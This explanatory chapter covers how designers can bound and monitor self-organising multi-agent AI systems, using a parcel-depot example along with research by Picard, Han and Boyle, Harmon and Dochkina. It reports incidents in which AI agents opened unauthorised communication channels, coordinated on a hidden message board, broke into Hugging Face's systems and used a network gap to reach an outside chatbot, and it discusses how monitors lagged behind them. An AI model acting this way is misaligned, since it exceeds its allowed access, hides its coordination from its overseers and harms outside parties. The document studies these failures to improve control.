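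OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld details such as the exact size of agents' budgets, which would help explain why some agents became coordinators. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The lack of a control group is a more serious problem for working out what caused the organisation. The transcripts cover agents that used the board, and nobody has published a comparison with the tens of thousands that did not. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out a related weakness in the original report on the wiki, which used quotes from the agents' posts to establish that they coordinated, but did not compare their activity with what chance would produce. For the July board, the lack of a comparison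 matters more for claims about hundreds of agents than for cases where a transcript shows one agent reading a message and changing its plans, as D did. Copies of one model with similar tasks would often do similar things at similar times without any coordination.

The role of training is the most important unknown. OpenAI believes that agents began opening unauthorised channels because they generalised from training in which they were allowed to work together. Its monitors also recorded a rising rate of serious cases during a training run that contributed to the main model. If this explanation is right, some of the relevant learning happened through changes to the model's parameters, weeks before the July board existed. No outsider has checked it, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Later experiments suggest that small details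 of the set-up also matter. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), removing one routine instruction about checking the workspace cut one model's coordination from 50 of 50 trials to 1 of 50.

### Was it a new kind of structure?

The organisation of July 2026 was clearly a new kind of structure compared with the specification, but that is a weak test, because the specification had no links between agents and even two agents exchanging a greeting would have passed. A stricter test compares the organisation with the board on the first evening, when agents already had names and could ask questions, answer them and share results.

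Some of the later changes, then, were only reassignment, such as the founder handing its projects to a duplicate with a larger budget. The chains of delegation were closer to rearrangement, because agents built them by passing requests on, and an assignment is a firmer kind of request. Recruiters are a borderline case. They also worked by making requests, but they looked for volunteers for other agents' experiments, which no agent had done on the first evening.

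Owners, vetoes, mailboxes and signatures were new even by this standard. A description of the first evening has no terms for an agent with the sole right to change a file, or for a message that counts only if its sender can prove who it is. But programmers already used all of these, and OpenAI had trained some of its models to delegate, so the agents had probably learned these practices from human text and from training. They still had to decide which ones to use on this board, and when.

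Signing is the clearest example of experience leading to a new rule. The agents presumably knew about digital signatures from the start, yet METR found no signed messages in the first four days. The first appeared about half an hour after an agent reported the impersonation, along with a policy whose stated reason was the impersonation. In that half hour, the agents had read about a failure that a signature could have prevented, but the model's parameters had not changed.

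## What a designer can still predict and guarantee

On the morning the July agents began to sign messages, their organisation changed between seven and eight o'clock, so anyone who had checked it at seven would have had to check it again. Picard and colleagues describe this problem as a spectrum, with full adaptation at one end and full checkability at the other.

A designer who writes only the behaviour of individual agents leaves the system free to adapt, but finds it hard to show that the system will reach an acceptable state or ever stop changing. A designer who specifies the whole organisation can check whether the system follows it, but would have to foresee every change the system might need. Between these extremes, a designer can check some properties, or check all of them under stated assumptions. At the depot, the designer might prove that every parcel always has exactly one courier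 responsible for it, without being able to predict which courier.

### Too many structures to test

The obvious way to keep an adaptive system safe would be to test every structure it could adopt. Suppose a structure is just a pattern of directed links, each of which runs from one agent to another. Each of n agents can have a link to n − 1 others, and each link is either present or absent, so the number of patterns is:

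2^(n(n−1))

| Agents | Possible links | Patterns | Patterns if the agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,608 |
| 10 | 90 | about 1.2 × 10²⁷ | about 3.4 × 10²⁰ |

A computer that tested a billion patterns a second would need about 39 billion years to test every pattern for ten agents, or about 11,000 years if it treated the agents as interchangeable. The table also allows for only one type of link. If each link can be absent or one of the three types in MOISE+, five agents have about 1.1 trillion patterns. The count leaves out new kinds of structure, because the designer has no terms for listing them.

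A guarantee must therefore rest on invariants, which are properties that hold whatever structure the agents adopt. A designer can often establish one by checking the permitted changes instead of the structures they lead to. For example, when one of Gaston's team-forming agents, A, dropped a neighbour, B, it linked to one of B's other neighbours, C. A could still reach B through C, so a network that was connected before the change was connected after it. The same argument covers every later change, so the designer doesn't have to inspect the resulting networks. The argument assumes that changes happen one at a time. If A and C both dropped B at the same moment, each relying on the other's link to B, B could end up cut off.

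Invariants like this one can be true of a system that does nothing useful. A depot whose vans never leave obeys every rule about where vans may drive. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, therefore judge each way of restricting a system by two numbers. Risk is the worst-case probability of some prohibited effect, and service is the amount of useful work that continues. An intervention J is good enough if:

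Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Here ε is the highest acceptable risk and u is the lowest acceptable level of service. Shutting everything down would meet any limit on risk but fail any requirement for service. Han and Boyle want at least one authorised intervention to meet both limits at every stage of a system's growth, though it can differ between stages. Their paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

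### Rules that agents cannot break, and rules with a price

Picard and colleagues distinguish regimented constraints, which agents cannot violate, from enforced constraints, which they can. At the depot, a gate that stays shut unless a van has a valid route is a regimented constraint. A requirement to report deliveries, backed by a penalty, is an enforced one.

A regimented constraint guarantees its property as long as every relevant action must pass through the mechanism that enforces it. It can cover only what that mechanism can detect, so a gate can stop an unauthorised van but not a careless driver. It also blocks helpful exceptions. If software had enforced agent B's ownership of the file that agent D restored in July 2026, the file would have stayed missing until B returned.

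An enforced constraint allows such exceptions but guarantees nothing about any single action. An agent that cares only about its expected reward will break the rule whenever:

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose skipping a report saves a courier time worth 6 points, the penalty is 10 points, and the dispatcher notices half the missing reports. The expected penalty is 5 points, so couriers gain by skipping reports, and those that learn by trial and error will discover this. If the dispatcher starts noticing 70% of missing reports, the expected penalty rises to 7 points and the rule holds again, until the couriers discover which reports the dispatcher seldom checks. The hardness setting in MOISE+MARL lets a designer set a constraint anywhere between these two types.

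*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a guarantee about averages. A policy uses an agent's steps so far and its proposed next action to calculate the probability that the action would violate a rule. A central engine applies such policies across a fleet of agents and keeps the expected number of violations within a limit. If the limit were one violation a day, the fleet could take 1,000 actions a day that each had a 0.1% chance of violating a rule.

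An average of one violation a day doesn't show how violations cluster. It could mean a hundred at once every hundred days, which is a real possibility if the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same mistakes. The designer would also need to revise the probabilities after the agents reorganised, since an action that was harmless in the old structure may be risky in the new one.

### Rules that give way

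Strict rules can also halt a system if they conflict or conditions change. Harmon, DeLoach and Robby's *Trace-Based Specification of Law and Guidance Policies for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes law policies, which always apply, from guidance policies, which the system can set aside. Either type may restrict which agents take which roles, how the system's goals are structured, or how an agent plays its role.

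Agents must follow the guidance policies as long as the system can make progress towards its goal. When it can't, the system temporarily suspends policies, starting with the least important. Suppose the depot has a policy that no courier serves two zones, and a more important one that fragile parcels never go in the west van, which has poor suspension. If the east van breaks down, the dispatcher first lets another courier cover two zones. It puts fragile parcels in the west van only if that isn't enough.

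Since a bad guidance policy cannot block the system for good, agents can experiment with new ones fairly safely. Harmon, DeLoach and colleagues (2008), in *Leveraging Organizational Guidance Policies with Learning to Self-Tune Multiagent Systems*, had a system learn such policies from its failures. After each failure, the learner looks for a rule that forbids the assignment that led to it. It starts with the broadest rule, "never make this assignment", and narrows it until its score is high enough:

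score = 1 − matching good situations / (all good situations + all bad situations + matching bad situations)

Suppose the east courier has carried fragile parcels in ten different situations, and seven ended well and three in breakages. The rule "never give fragile parcels to the east courier" matches all ten and scores 1 − 7/(7 + 3 + 3) = 0.46. This is below the 0.6 threshold Harmon and colleagues used, so the learner tries a narrower rule. If all three breakages but only one of the successes came after a full morning round, the rule "no fragile parcels after a full round" scores 1 − 1/13 = 0.92, and the system adopts it.

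One test simulated reviewers for a scientific conference. Some reviewers never failed, some failed 70% of the time after two reviews, and others failed 70% of the time on certain types of paper. The learner produced fewer than ten policies in every run. With these policies, the system failed far less often than it did without any, and no more often than it did with policies an expert had written by hand. Only the list of policies changed with experience; the reviewers themselves did not learn.

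The ability to suspend policies mattered. Harmon and colleagues also tried a learner that avoided bad situations without recording which assignment had caused them. It could forbid every agent but one from attempting a goal, and if that agent always failed, the system kept choosing it for ever. The learner that forbids particular assignments may eventually forbid all of them, but the system then suspends the policies and tries agents until one succeeds.

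Guidance policies therefore protect a system against its own rules, but they give weaker protection in a crisis. If a policy against driving into floodwater were a guidance policy, it would be suspended just when every other road was closed, so it has to be a law policy, even if some parcels then stay at the depot. Couriers that learned how suspension worked might also let jobs stall to get rid of a policy they disliked. The simulated reviewers could not do this, because their failure rates were fixed.

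### Verification and simulation

Model checking automatically explores every state a model of a system can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. The depot's designer could use it to confirm that no sequence of handover messages leaves a parcel with two couriers or with none. The model would need only two couriers, one parcel and the messages between the couriers. The result would hold for any network of couriers, provided that every handover involves just two couriers and follows the same procedure.

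This is a strong guarantee about the model, but it fails if the real couriers behave differently. The computation needed also grows quickly with the size of the model, because each added agent multiplies the number of states. Agents built on language models are even harder to verify, because there is no short description of what they might do. A designer can instead verify the ordinary software that carries out the agents' requests, assuming that they may request anything. The designer can then prove that a van cannot leave without authorisation, but not that the couriers will plan a sensible round.

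Some checks can run while the system adapts. *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) describes a network of body sensors in which running a sensor more often affects both reliability and cost. The designers work out formulae for these effects, and the running system uses them to find an action that brings reliability and cost back to their targets. It can search every available action because the designers listed them all. If the sensors developed a new action, the formulae would not cover it.

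Simulation needs no such list, but it only samples the possible outcomes. If a property holds in all of 3,000 independent runs, a designer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000 under the same conditions. Simulation predicts some properties better than others. If Rachum and colleagues had trained one more population, its dominance pattern would very probably have been a straight ranking, though probably one not seen in the earlier populations. The designer of such a system could predict the kind of structure with some confidence, but not which agent would come top.

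Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine several types of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls this a goal. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

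### Freezing what the agents have learned

A designer can also let agents find a good organisation and then stop them changing it. Picard and colleagues suggest that an organisation could first emerge, after which the designer records it and builds it into the system as a specification. The depot could let its couriers work out their own handover routes for a month, write down the best arrangement and then require it. The designer would then need to test one structure instead of a million.

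The frozen structure reflects the month in which the couriers learned it, and it works less well as conditions change. Picard and colleagues propose that the system later reorganise by editing the specification, and return to self-organisation when none of the organisations it knows is good enough.

Agents can still change what they send to each other when the links between them are frozen. The couriers could keep every permitted route and still begin to use handover requests to give each other orders. Stopping training is not enough either, since the July agents organised themselves while their parameters were fixed. To freeze such agents, an operator would also have to reset their notes, conversation history and anything they had written to shared storage, and would lose useful experience along with the unwanted habits.

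### Watching for drift

If a designer lets the structure change, the operator can compare the observed organisation with a baseline. Suppose 10% to 20% of the depot's handovers normally bypass the dispatcher. An alarm at 30% would give some warning that the couriers were forming a flat network, though it might also go off during the December rush. Monitoring doesn't prevent anything by itself, so it helps only if it covers the right activity and somebody acts in time.

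Neither condition was met before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' reasoning but was not running it on the evaluations involved. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

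Detection worked better on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By OpenAI's account, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The July message board became busy in about three hours, so a delay that long could give agents time to establish conventions and share what they had found.

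Ordinary performance figures may also miss the most important change. Han and Boyle point out that a system can deliver more and break no rules while an old restriction stops working unnoticed. The only way to find out is to apply the restriction. The depot could close a zone as a drill on a quiet day and check whether all the vans stay out.

### Why roles do not contain agents that share resources

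Han and Boyle illustrate this with a delivery system like a larger version of the depot. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication network. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, the checkers learn to keep verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken relays. When the supervisor next closes a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, and vehicles keep arriving.

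Every agent in this example stays within its role and passes its own permission check, but the restriction fails because of what the agents can do together through stored routes and shared relays. The example is hypothetical, but real cases work in the same way. The July agents could organise themselves without any specified links because they all had access to one service for installing software. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as a memory aid. Other agents found the note and started using the same place to work together.

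Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. The box-carrying robots formed their one-way corridors without communicating, and the rival copies in Anthropic's conflict experiment noticed each other partly through changes on a shared machine. Whenever an agent can alter something that another notices, it can influence that agent, whatever their roles are. Assigned roles affect how agents usually behave, but they don't limit how the agents can organise unless something also controls the shared resources.

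A designer could give each agent its own copy of everything, which removes the channel but also prevents useful cooperation. Han and Boyle prefer to control the final effect. In their example, the system that sends out vehicles would accept a request only with a current authorisation for that region. The checkers could keep their old routes, since a route alone would no longer be enough to send a vehicle. The designer has to install and test this gate before the old restriction stops working, and the gate protects the region only while every vehicle has to pass through it. Han and Boyle therefore suggest recording what each restriction depends on, and rechecking it whenever someone adds a relay or lets dispatchers delegate their authority.

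OpenAI's later measures also act on connections and outputs more than on roles. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training frontier models without internet access, monitoring all research use of them and requiring a safety review before each wider release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

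### Setting limits and leaving the rest open

Picard and colleagues suggest that a specification could set boundaries for self-organisation instead of prescribing its result. Regimented constraints would cover what the agents must never do. Enforced constraints would cover the rest, and agents could break them to explore new arrangements. At the depot, the rule about the gate might be regimented, while a courier that left its zone would receive a small penalty. If couriers kept leaving their zones and deliveries got faster, the designer could redraw the zones.

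This seems the most promising way to combine the two ends of the spectrum, though Picard and colleagues proposed it only as future work. The approach requires the designer to know in advance which rules protect something essential. Han and Boyle's example shows how difficult that is, because keeping a verified route seems efficient and harmless but causes a problem when somebody needs to close a region.

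Dochkina makes a related proposal for language-model agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, with three rings of decisions:

| Ring | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Mission, values and an agent's right to sit out a task | Humans only |
| Standards | Performance measures, governance and audits | The system proposes and humans approve |
| Protocols | Coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds | The system, which tests alternatives against each other |

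Dochkina argues that humans should control why the system acts, and that the system should have more freedom over how it acts. She calls this framework a theoretical model and has not tested it. Her argument that agents need boundaries rests on the poor results of the Shared protocol, but those agents did badly because they duplicated each other's roles, which human control of the mission would not have fixed.

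The line between why and how may also be in the wrong place for safety. The July agents kept the aim of passing their test, and the damage came from changing how they pursued it. A setting in the outer ring could likewise weaken a control in the inner one. If the depot's agents decided that dispatchers could delegate their authority, deliveries might speed up, but a delegate might also bypass the gate. Han and Boyle argue that permission to make a system faster should not include permission to weaken its controls, so any change that does both would need separate approval.

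### When strict structure does harm

A designer who forbade every unplanned change would create other risks. If only one agent at the depot may plan the day and its computer fails, four working vans stand idle. In the factory simulation by Horling and colleagues, delays for the most complicated product were much longer when the organisation stayed fixed. Agent D's countdown before restoring the missing file was unplanned, and it solved the problem with little risk to anyone else's work.

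Dochkina tested resilience by removing agents at random, removing the best-connected agents, or replacing the model behind a quarter of them. In groups of 32, work quality recovered within one round each time. Recovery is easier, though, when each round brings a new task and leaves little unfinished work to rescue. More freedom did not always make groups more resilient. On Dochkina's resilience score, agents that took turns choosing roles in a fixed order reached 0.829, those with a central coordinator reached 0.774, and those that chose all at once and independently reached only 0.589.

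The ability to recover from damage can also defeat a deliberate restriction. When a supervisor cuts a relay to stop deliveries into a closed region, a repair agent detects only a broken link and may build another. Han and Boyle propose letting repair agents suggest new connections freely, while a process that the agents cannot modify implements only those that keep current restrictions in force. The depot would then recover from ordinary breakdowns a little more slowly, because even harmless repairs would have to wait for approval.
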